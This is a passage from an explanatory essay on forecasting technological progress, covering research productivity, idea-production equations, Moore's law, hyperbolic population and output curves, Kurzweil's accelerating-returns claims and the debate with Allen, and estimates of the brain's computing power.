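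The criticism is more damaging to comparisons between fields. Bloom and colleagues used percentage gains for chips and crops but absolute gains for medicine, reasoning that life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that if researchers choose the unit that makes past output look steady, any increase in effort will appear as a fall in productivity. They calculate that medical research productivity falls 1.9-fold if they measure gains in percentages, but rises slightly if they assume each idea matters less than the last.

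They also question the 18-fold figure. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors, gives an 8-fold rise. Guzey and colleagues then show that three further assumptions could turn this into a fall:

- Half of semiconductor research now concerns products other than processors, such as solar cells.
- The most talented engineers have moved to software, which cuts the average researcher's output to a quarter.
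- Older companies have become twice as slow at using ideas.

They chose these numbers for illustration, and acknowledge that constant research effort is very unlikely. Bloom and colleagues reply that counting researchers by their pay already allows for a loss of talent, though Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay reflects ability so closely. Even if effort rose only 8-fold, it had to double about every 14 years.

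The economy-wide result is weaker because it depends on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. This measure clearly reflects much besides invention. In the United States, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measured invention more directly by following the patents of American firms over 45 years. It found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents, which differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones, per research dollar as in 1977. Firms' growth had weakened for reasons other than a shortage of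 patents. Asterisk attributes the slower growth to inventive firms struggling to win customers from less productive rivals, but acknowledges that it is unclear why they struggle.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that research in American manufacturing became more effective at raising productivity between 1976 and 2018. They also concluded that new technologies became obsolete sooner, which may be why the economy as a whole gained less.

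These findings are good evidence against the claim that ideas are running out everywhere. They are much weaker evidence about a single metric such as transistor density, because a firm can keep inventing by moving to new problems. Ando and colleagues accept that narrow fields get "fished out", and give transistor counts as an example.

### The equation for new ideas

Economists often describe this process with an equation in which progress depends on both current effort and past discoveries:

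dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, approximated by the metric, and S is research effort. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how progress scales with research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. They can help by providing better tools and knowledge, or hinder by using up the easier ideas.

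Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(φ − 1)

If effort stays constant, only the last factor changes, so the outcome depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1.

| φ | Growth rate after A doubles, with constant effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A quarter of what it was | Fades quickly; even absolute gains shrink |
| 0 | Half | Fades; equal absolute gains each year |
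| 0.5 | 71% | Fades slowly; absolute gains keep rising |
| 1 | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 141% | Rising growth rate, reaching infinity at a finite date |

A technology's improvement can therefore slow even when earlier ideas make new ones easier to find. At φ = 0.5, earlier ideas help, but not enough to maintain the percentage rate of improvement.

When φ is below 1, growth stays steady only if rising effort exactly makes up for the growing difficulty. If effort grows at a rate n, the factor S^λ grows at λ · n, while A^(φ − 1) shrinks at (1 − φ) · g. Setting these equal gives

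g = λ · n / (1 − φ).

If n is zero, the only steady growth rate is zero. When ideas get harder to find in this sense, exponential improvement lasts only as long as its inputs also grow exponentially.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes two reviews by Neves and Sequeira of earlier estimates. One found that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish weakly, which suggests a φ slightly below 1. The other found that returns to extra research inputs diminish fairly strongly, so λ is well below 1.

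For transistors, g was 0.35 and n about 0.067, so each percentage point of growth in effort went with about 5.2 points of growth in the count. Suppose that λ is 1, which makes φ about 0.81, and that the industry had frozen its research effort in 2014. The growth rate t years later would have been

0.35 / (1 + 0.067 · t).

The growth rate would have taken 15 years to fall by half, and over those years the count would have risen about 38-fold instead of 190-fold. If λ were 0.5, the same fall would have taken 30 years. In this model, freezing the inputs produces a long slowdown rather than a sudden plateau.

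### An input that triples every year

The effort put into a technology can't grow faster than the economy forever. If spending on it started at 0.1% of world output, or roughly $120 billion a year, and tripled annually, it would exceed total world output within seven years, so its growth would have to slow before then.

| Years from the start | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
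| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 7 | 219% |

If spending on a technology starts at a thousandth of world output and triples every year, it would equal the whole of world output after log(1,000) / log(3) = 6.3 years. Economic growth of 3% a year would postpone this by about two months. The practical limit comes earlier, because after about five years this one technology would need a quarter of world output, which is roughly what the world invests in everything from housing to power stations. If nobody will spend more than 10% of world output on it, the tripling must end after 4.2 years.

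If spending on an input starts at 0.1% of world output and triples every year, it reaches 10% in 4.2 years. Starting at 0.01% adds only 2.1 years. Falling prices also extend the trend. If the input gets 30% cheaper each year, its quantity can triple while spending grows only 2.1-fold, so spending that starts at 0.1% takes 6.2 years to reach 10%.

Once spending has reached its maximum share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. Inputs that triple every year grow at a continuous rate of 110% a year, while the economy grows at about 3%, so the technology's steady growth rate would eventually fall by a factor of about 37. The slowdown would also be quick. In the frozen-effort formula, the growth rate takes 1/(λ · n) years to halve. If λ is 1, that is 15 years for transistors but about 11 months for a technology whose inputs had been tripling. Duplicated effort would make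 the fall slower, but a trend that depends on rapidly growing inputs would still slow much faster when they stop growing than one whose inputs had grown slowly.

### Transistor density and cost in 2025 and 2026

The pace of Moore's law now depends heavily on the metric used. In late 2025, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass-producing its "2-nanometre" chips, a name that no longer corresponds to any dimension of the transistor. By the company's own figures, a typical mix of circuits is about 15% denser than in the previous generation, which was about 30% denser than the one introduced in 2020. Nvidia's largest AI processors have improved faster, partly because Nvidia has joined two large pieces of silicon in one package since 2024.

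| Metric | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per Nvidia processor, 2022–26 | 80 billion to 336 billion | 1.9 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon in those processors | 80 billion to 168 billion | 3.7 years |
| Density of a typical TSMC chip, 2020–25 | 1.5-fold | About 8.5 years |

The cost of a transistor has stopped falling. Google engineer Milind Shah calculated in 2023 that it had been roughly flat since the chip generation introduced around 2012. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but trade reports in 2025 put a 2-nanometre wafer at around $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. If those reports are right, a wafer costs 50% more and holds 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs about 30% more.

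Moore's original observation was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, and by that measure the trend has ended. Customers still pay for new generations of processors because they do more work per second and per unit of electricity. Cheaper transistors once expanded the market that funded the next round of research. That funding now depends on whether buyers will keep spending more on each processor.

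## Is technology as a whole speeding up towards a date?

Some forecasters argue that technological progress as a whole has a rising growth rate, and that the trend points to a date when change will become almost unimaginably fast. They can accept that every individual technology levels off, as long as faster successors keep arriving. Overall progress has no agreed measure, so they have used stand-ins such as world population, economic output, computing power per dollar and lists of historic milestones.

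### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically a simple hyperbola. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of it. Late in 2026 the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The fit left a margin of 5.5 years either way, and the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

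The three researchers expected population growth to speed up because people can communicate and cooperate. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food and space, but a larger human population might be better at overcoming hazards and so grow faster. The date also looked stable. They calculated that Charlemagne, with suitable data, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

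They did not think the population could become infinite. They wanted governments to hold it steady by bringing the average family down to just above two children.

### Why a rising growth rate gives a date

Suppose a metric x grows according to

dx/dt = a · x^(1 + δ)

where a and δ are constants. Dividing by x gives its growth rate, g = a · x^δ. If δ is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If δ is above zero, the rate rises with the level.

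To find the date, consider the quantity x^(−δ), which shrinks as x grows. The chain rule gives its rate of change as −δ · x^(−δ−1) · dx/dt, which equals −δ · a. That is a constant, so x^(−δ) falls in a straight line. When it hits zero, x is infinite. If the growth rate today is g₀, this happens after

1 / (δ · g₀) years.

For a metric now growing at 2% a year, the results are:

| δ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until infinity |
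|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 500 years |
| 0.5 | 71% | 100 years |
| 1 | 50% | 50 years |

With δ = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take only 50 years. In the equation for new ideas, an exponent φ above 1 has the same effect, with δ equal to φ − 1.

Any δ above zero gives a finite date, but a small change in δ moves that date a lot. When the data contain errors, several combinations of exponent and date may fit about equally well. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date for population, and each fitted with a slightly different exponent.

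### When and why population left the curve

World population was above von Foerster's curve for most of the three decades after the article. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the curve with modern population figures.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate the curve needs | Actual growth rate |
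|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% | 0.9% |

Population growth peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen notes in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). By the mid-1970s the growth rate was lower than the curve required. But the population was by then about half a billion above the curve, so it did not fall below it until about 1993, the date given in IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

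This delay helps explain why researchers date the break differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts it in the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says it became evident from the late 1970s. A forecaster who watched only total population would have noticed the change about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

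Population left the curve because parents chose to have fewer children, not because food or space ran out. Death rates fell, much as von Foerster's argument about cooperation would suggest, but the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK.

Better data also undermine the apparent stability of the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted modern population estimates going back to 10,000 BC and found several phases instead of one hyperbola. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BC and then sped up slowly until about 1700. Around that time the number of people added each year quadrupled, which Yakovenko links to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A hyperbola fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well and reaches infinity in 2030, but the curve for the years before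 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have missed von Foerster's date by about 1,100 years rather than 110.

Yakovenko then altered the hyperbola so that it peaks instead of rising to infinity, and predicted a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The forecast went wrong within a few years, even though the curve closely fit three centuries of data. By United Nations estimates, the population had already reached that number in 2025 and was still growing by about 70 million a year.

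### From people to economic output

The economist Michael Kremer gave the population hyperbola a firmer theory in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to the number of people. Kremer also assumed that, for most of history, the food supply limited population, so better technology soon led to more people instead of richer ones. Together these give

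growth rate of population = b · (growth rate of technology) = b · c · N

where b and c are constants. The growth rate rises in proportion to the level, which is the case δ = 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster per year. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. The Old World started with the most land and people, and by 1500 it had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. The ranking fits the theory, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

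Economic output also appeared to be heading for infinity at a specific date. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of world output from AD 1 to 1973 almost perfectly fit a hyperbola with a squared denominator, for which δ is 0.5. The fitted curve reaches infinity in 2005, but world output was still growing at its usual few per cent a year then.

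David Roodman made a more careful attempt in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC. The model includes random shocks, so output can run ahead of its expected path or fall behind it. The fit therefore gives a range of dates for output becoming infinite, with 2047 in the middle. Roodman did not take this as a literal forecast, because no economy can produce an infinite amount. Roodman thinks the result suggests that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could explode or collapse instead of settling into steady growth.

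Two objections apply to both Kremer and Roodman. The first is that the early data are poor. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and researchers filled many gaps with guesses about how fast people must have multiplied. The second is that such data can't distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate periods of exponential growth with a jump at the Industrial Revolution, as Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Yakovenko's separate phases strengthen that doubt. If growth did come in separate periods, past accelerations had their own causes, and we can't predict the date of the next one from the record.

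The other objection is that the feedback loop has broken. More output once meant more people, who produced more ideas and so more output, but in rich countries extra output no longer leads to extra births. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* dates the end of the old pattern to around 1960, and growth in recent decades has also been surprisingly slow by the standard of Roodman's model. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has since averaged about 3%. Anyone forecasting hyperbolic growth in output therefore has to explain what would restart the feedback.

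### The law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim that technology as a whole is speeding up towards a date. He named the "law of accelerating returns" in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, set out its mathematics in a 2001 essay and based the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* on it. The "singularity" in the title means a time when technological change becomes so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history.

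In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a three-part mechanism for acceleration. People use each generation of technology to build the next, as engineers use computers to design better computers. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it. And when one approach reaches the top of its S-curve, the pressure to find another grows, so a new approach takes over and the overall trend continues.

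The main evidence concerns computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known machines from across the twentieth century, which belong to five generations of hardware:

1. electromechanical calculators, like those used for the 1890 American census
2. machines built from relays
3. vacuum-tube computers
4. computers built from separate transistors
5. integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law

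The points curved upward on a logarithmic plot because the doubling time shortened. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. Moore's law was the latest part of this much older trend. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

The model behind the curve is short. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use, which is V times the amount spent on computing, N. So

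growth rate of V = k · N

where k is a constant. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V, and the result is a double exponential. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the data is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

A double exponential rises very fast, but unlike a hyperbola it never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's dates instead mark when machines would reach certain thresholds. The formula predicts that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2023 and all human brains around 2049, given Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's books also predict that a machine will pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation that judges can't tell from a person's, by 2029. They date the singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence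 created in one year is supposed to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Smith recounts in a *Times of Israel* blog post that Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date.

The model and the fitted curve don't match well. In the fitted curve, the growth rate of computing power increases 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year. In the model, the growth rate rises in proportion to spending. But spending on computing grew far more than 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, as computing went from a few tabulating machines to a global industry. If k had been constant, computing power would have accelerated much more than it did. It probably accelerated less because each improvement took more effort than the last, as it did for transistors.

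Hardware since 2001 has also fallen short of the curve. For 2023 the formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in late 2022 at $1,599 performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second. Per dollar, that is less than a hundredth of the predicted figure, even after allowing for inflation. If we count the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, the shortfall is about thirtyfold. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially for two more decades, but on this comparison it doubled roughly every year and a half, while the formula's rising growth rate required the doubling time to fall below a year.

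### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil makes a much stronger claim about technology in general. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

A constant ten-year doubling gives nearly 15,000 years of progress, and Kurzweil gets the higher figure by assuming that the doubling also speeds up. *How Much Progress?*, a post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, calculates that the claim implies 7% more progress each year than the year before, and calls the claim wildly wrong.

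The same rule gives implausible results when applied to the past. If the rate had always doubled every decade, everything people achieved before 2000 would equal only 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Everything before 1900, including farming, writing, printing and the steam engine, would equal about five days. Kurzweil avoids this by assuming that the rate doubled more slowly in the past, and he credits the twentieth century with about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate. But progress has no unit, so nobody can measure whether the doubling time was ten years or fifty.

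### Counting milestones

Kurzweil uses the gap between major events in place of such a unit. *The Singularity Is Near* charts milestones such as the origin of life, the first stone tools, farming, printing and the computer. Each chart plots the time from one milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, on logarithmic axes. The points fall close to a straight line, so the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

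Such a line can come from the way people remember history. Recent events seem more vivid and left better records, so someone might list one great event from a billion years ago, one from 500 million years ago, one from 250 million and so on. Each gap would be half the one before, and the chart would show a perfectly straight line converging on the day the list was made. A scholar who compiled such a list in 1600 would have found progress converging on 1600. Kurzweil answered this partly by combining lists from many compilers, but they all lived at about the same time and shared the same view of the past.

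Some of the data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from them. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, revisits a study from two decades earlier that condensed 13 sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis assumed that all 28 were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the quiet time that followed. The complexity added is then

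ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the common importance and ΔT the time until the next milestone. A milestone that the next one follows after 10 years therefore adds ten times as much complexity as one with a gap of 100 years.

Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. The two described the data about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the most recent value. The exponential predicted five new milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve predicted the next two in about 2033 and 2078, with ever longer gaps after that. Modis argues that nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy has appeared since the 1990s, so the logistic forecast is proving more accurate.

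This test of the exponential version is fair but not very strict, because Modis decides which events count, and a supporter of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone, gene editing or conversational AI. The logistic curve places the midpoint of all growth in complexity since the Big Bang almost exactly at the last milestone on the list, around 1990. Wagenvoort's simulations showed that S-curves fitted to unfinished growth tend to level off too early, so a midpoint at the edge of the data is suspect.

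*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such predictions, describes the long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis as one about whether progress is exponential or in the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they differ only over how long the S-curves will take to level off. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor* (2014) shows how large that difference is, putting Modis's ceiling for computing at 10^25 and Kurzweil's forecast at 10^50 or more.

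The physicist Jonathan Huebner went further than Modis and argued in 2005 that innovation had been declining for more than a century. He took a published chronology of several thousand important innovations and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873, and by 2005 it had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. American patents per person had peaked around 1915.

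Huebner's figures measure innovations per person, so they can fall while the total rises. World population grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, but a larger population doesn't reduce the number of inventions each person can use. Historians may also take decades to recognise which recent inventions were important, so the latest counts may be too low. Huebner's result fits the evidence that research productivity declines, but it doesn't show that technology as a whole was slowing down. Huebner, Modis and Kurzweil all started from historians' lists, but Huebner found a fall, Modis found a peak and Kurzweil found explosive growth.

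### Economic tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic statistics rather than lists of inventions. Fast progress in computing speeds up the whole economy only if computing also becomes a large part of it. If computing improves by 20% a year and accounts for 5% of spending, it adds about one percentage point to economic growth. If its share rises to 50%, it adds ten points. But if people spend a smaller share of their income on computing as it gets cheaper, sectors that improve slowly, such as housing and care, come to dominate the economy, and growth slows.

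A similar argument applies to production. If machines can easily replace workers, firms should use many more machines as they get cheaper. Capital owners' share of national income should then rise towards 100%, and productivity growth should rise too.

Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity came out negative, and he concluded that it was not near. Productivity growth had not risen, and capital per unit of output was not climbing as the theory required. Capital's share of income had grown, but so slowly that the singularity would be many decades away even if the trend continued.

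These tests are better than milestone charts because anyone can repeat them with new data and they could have come out the other way. But they can only detect a process that is already changing the economy. Nordhaus's data predate the large AI investments of the 2020s and would not have shown the effects of a technology that firms had not yet adopted.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil in a *Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They argued that the law of accelerating returns describes past rates of change and is not a physical law, so it could stop holding. They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because running existing programs faster would not make them intelligent.

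Most of the article concerns what better software would require. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks the argument into steps:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as hardware.
2. Researchers could get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, which is unlikely.
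4. Copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, so it meets the same obstacle.
5. Building something equivalent from scratch is unlikely too, because AI research is far from the goal and is not improving exponentially.

The third step rests on what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. In extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they argue that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they look deeper into a natural system, and that each level of understanding reveals a harder one below it. They also point out that breakthroughs in brain science come irregularly, without the smooth acceleration seen in chips. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.

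The complexity brake resembles the idea that research gets harder as a field advances, but Allen and Greaves gave no measurements. AI Impacts comments that their argument gives too little support for its claims about speed. A forecaster needs some estimate of how slow progress is and how far away the goal is before concluding that 2045 is too early.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments of the 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the rest.

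Kurzweil answered the objection that the law is not a physical one by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very accurately. He argued that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable, while the overall trend in price and performance is smooth. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of enormous numbers of similar molecules, whereas a technology trend may depend on a few companies and their customers.

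Allen argued that trends work until they fail, and Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused one approach with the whole trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but the trend in computing continued with transistors. Kurzweil's argument holds for computing up to 2011, but airspeed shows that it doesn't hold for every technology.

The most original part of Kurzweil's reply concerns the brain's complexity. Allen and Greaves had suggested that each of the brain's structures and circuits is unique. Kurzweil answered that the genome, which contains the brain's design, is far too small to describe each one separately. Identifying one target among 100 billion nerve cells takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take more than 400 trillion bytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or less than a billion bytes, and Kurzweil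 estimated that removing repetition would leave tens of millions. The brain's design must therefore use the same patterns repeatedly. Kurzweil estimated that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains about a billion similar pattern-recognising units.

The genome limits how much design information people inherit, but not how difficult the brain is to understand. A short set of instructions can have results that are very hard to work out, and the genome acts only through the chemistry of cells and a growing body. The biologist PZ Myers had made a related objection a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Nerve cells of the same type look alike, but each has its own shape and connections. Those differences matter, and the genome does not specify them.

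Much of the missing detail comes from experience. Kurzweil agreed and replied that AI systems can learn from experience too. This turned out to be the most important answer in the exchange, although neither side wrote much about it.

### How the dispute turned out

AI researchers advanced mainly by building systems from scratch, the route that Allen and Greaves gave the least attention. They trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, images and other data. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) reports that the resulting language models match or exceed people on some language tasks. Researchers didn't need a scientific theory of human cognition to build these models, and they still understand only parts of how the trained networks work.

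The central premise of "The Singularity Isn't Near" was therefore wrong. Brain science may well have a complexity brake, but this did not stop software from improving, because the software did not depend on brain science. Cannon (2011) raised this objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the day after the article appeared. However, Cannon was thinking of scanning a brain and simulating it without understanding it, rather than of training.

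The brain provided some of the original inspiration. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* traces programs such as ChatGPT to network designs of the 1950s and 1960s, which loosely imitated connected nerve cells. But researchers had already had this simple idea for half a century when Allen and Greaves wrote. The later gains came from much more computation and data, and from training methods that engineers developed largely by experiment.

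Kurzweil did better, but not for the reasons the forecast emphasised. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called copying the brain's design the most compelling way to get intelligent software, and expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to scan the brain by 2030. The Scientist's *Speaking of Science* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 researchers would have reverse-engineered every region of the brain and taken from it the methods for intelligent machines. Language models arrived without any such project. Kurzweil made a much better forecast in a passage of the 2001 essay about other routes, predicting that networks trained on language would learn to read by the 2010s and that people would then have them read all the world's literature.

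Kurzweil's point about compact designs also holds up well for artificial systems. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 350 billion bytes. The program that defines the network and its training is millions of times smaller. Training on text set those numbers, so the engineers had to design how the network would learn, but not work out everything it would know.

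Allen and Greaves could still be right about some abilities. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* noted in 2025 that high benchmark scores had not consistently led to real-world success and that learning over long periods remained a weakness. It looked to biology for solutions. But engineers had already overcome many supposed obstacles without new brain science, so a gap is weak evidence that closing it requires a theory of the mind.

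The success of language models supports the claim that cheaper computing can lead to more intelligent software. It provides much less support for a general law of accelerating returns, because progress in one field where spending is growing rapidly doesn't show that the growth of technology as a whole is accelerating. It also doesn't confirm Kurzweil's date of 2045. In 2011 neither side had a metric for the ability of AI software, so Allen and Greaves could not show that it was improving too slowly, and Kurzweil had to base his date on hardware.

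## Can the computing power of brains or evolution date machine intelligence?

Forecasters can use a hardware trend to date machine intelligence only if they know how much computing it requires. Several have based that figure on biology. Some estimated how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does, then looked for the year when such a computer would be cheap. Others estimated how much computation it would take to create a machine with human abilities, using a human childhood or the whole of animal evolution as a guide.

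Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A machine's speed is the number of operations it performs per second (FLOP/s), while the size of a long computation is its total number of operations (FLOP).

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and robot vision programs already did something like the retina's work. The estimate has three steps:

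1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked the estimate of a brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

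Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Basis | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching in the brain and in circuits | A million linked chips within about ten years, given an effort like Apollo |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
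| 1998 | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his computing-power threshold tenfold and cut the assumed budget tenfold, but his predicted date hardly moved because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he first assumed.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay on accelerating returns counts connections between neurons instead. It assumes that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. The total is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. If computing power per dollar doubles every year and a half, the higher estimate delays the projected date by about eleven years.

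Moravec's price forecast was very good. The 2022 Nvidia graphics card that fell far short of Kurzweil's curve cost about $870 in 1998 money and reaches about 80% of Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card needs a computer around it and its operations differ from Moravec's instructions, but his forecast was still off by a few years at most, 24 years ahead.

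In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10^13 operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate of the computing power of a whole brain. This did not produce machine intelligence, and nobody had a program that could turn that speed into human abilities. Moravec expected some delay, and in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence in 2050, decades after the hardware was fast enough.

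Moravec also argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. AI companies have since spent far more than that to train single models, because they can run any number of copies of the result. The 1998 paper had described this advantage, suggesting that supercomputers at a factory could train programs that ordinary robots would copy.

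### How fast does a computer need to be?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough review of estimates of the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He sought a computing speed that would be enough for any mental task people can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for such a bridge but not the fewest that would do.

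| Method | Reasoning | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count signals between neurons and the arithmetic needed to model them | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional: Moravec's retina | Scale up a billion operations per second | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional: newer retina models | Scale up neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional: visual cortex | Scale up programs that recognise images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
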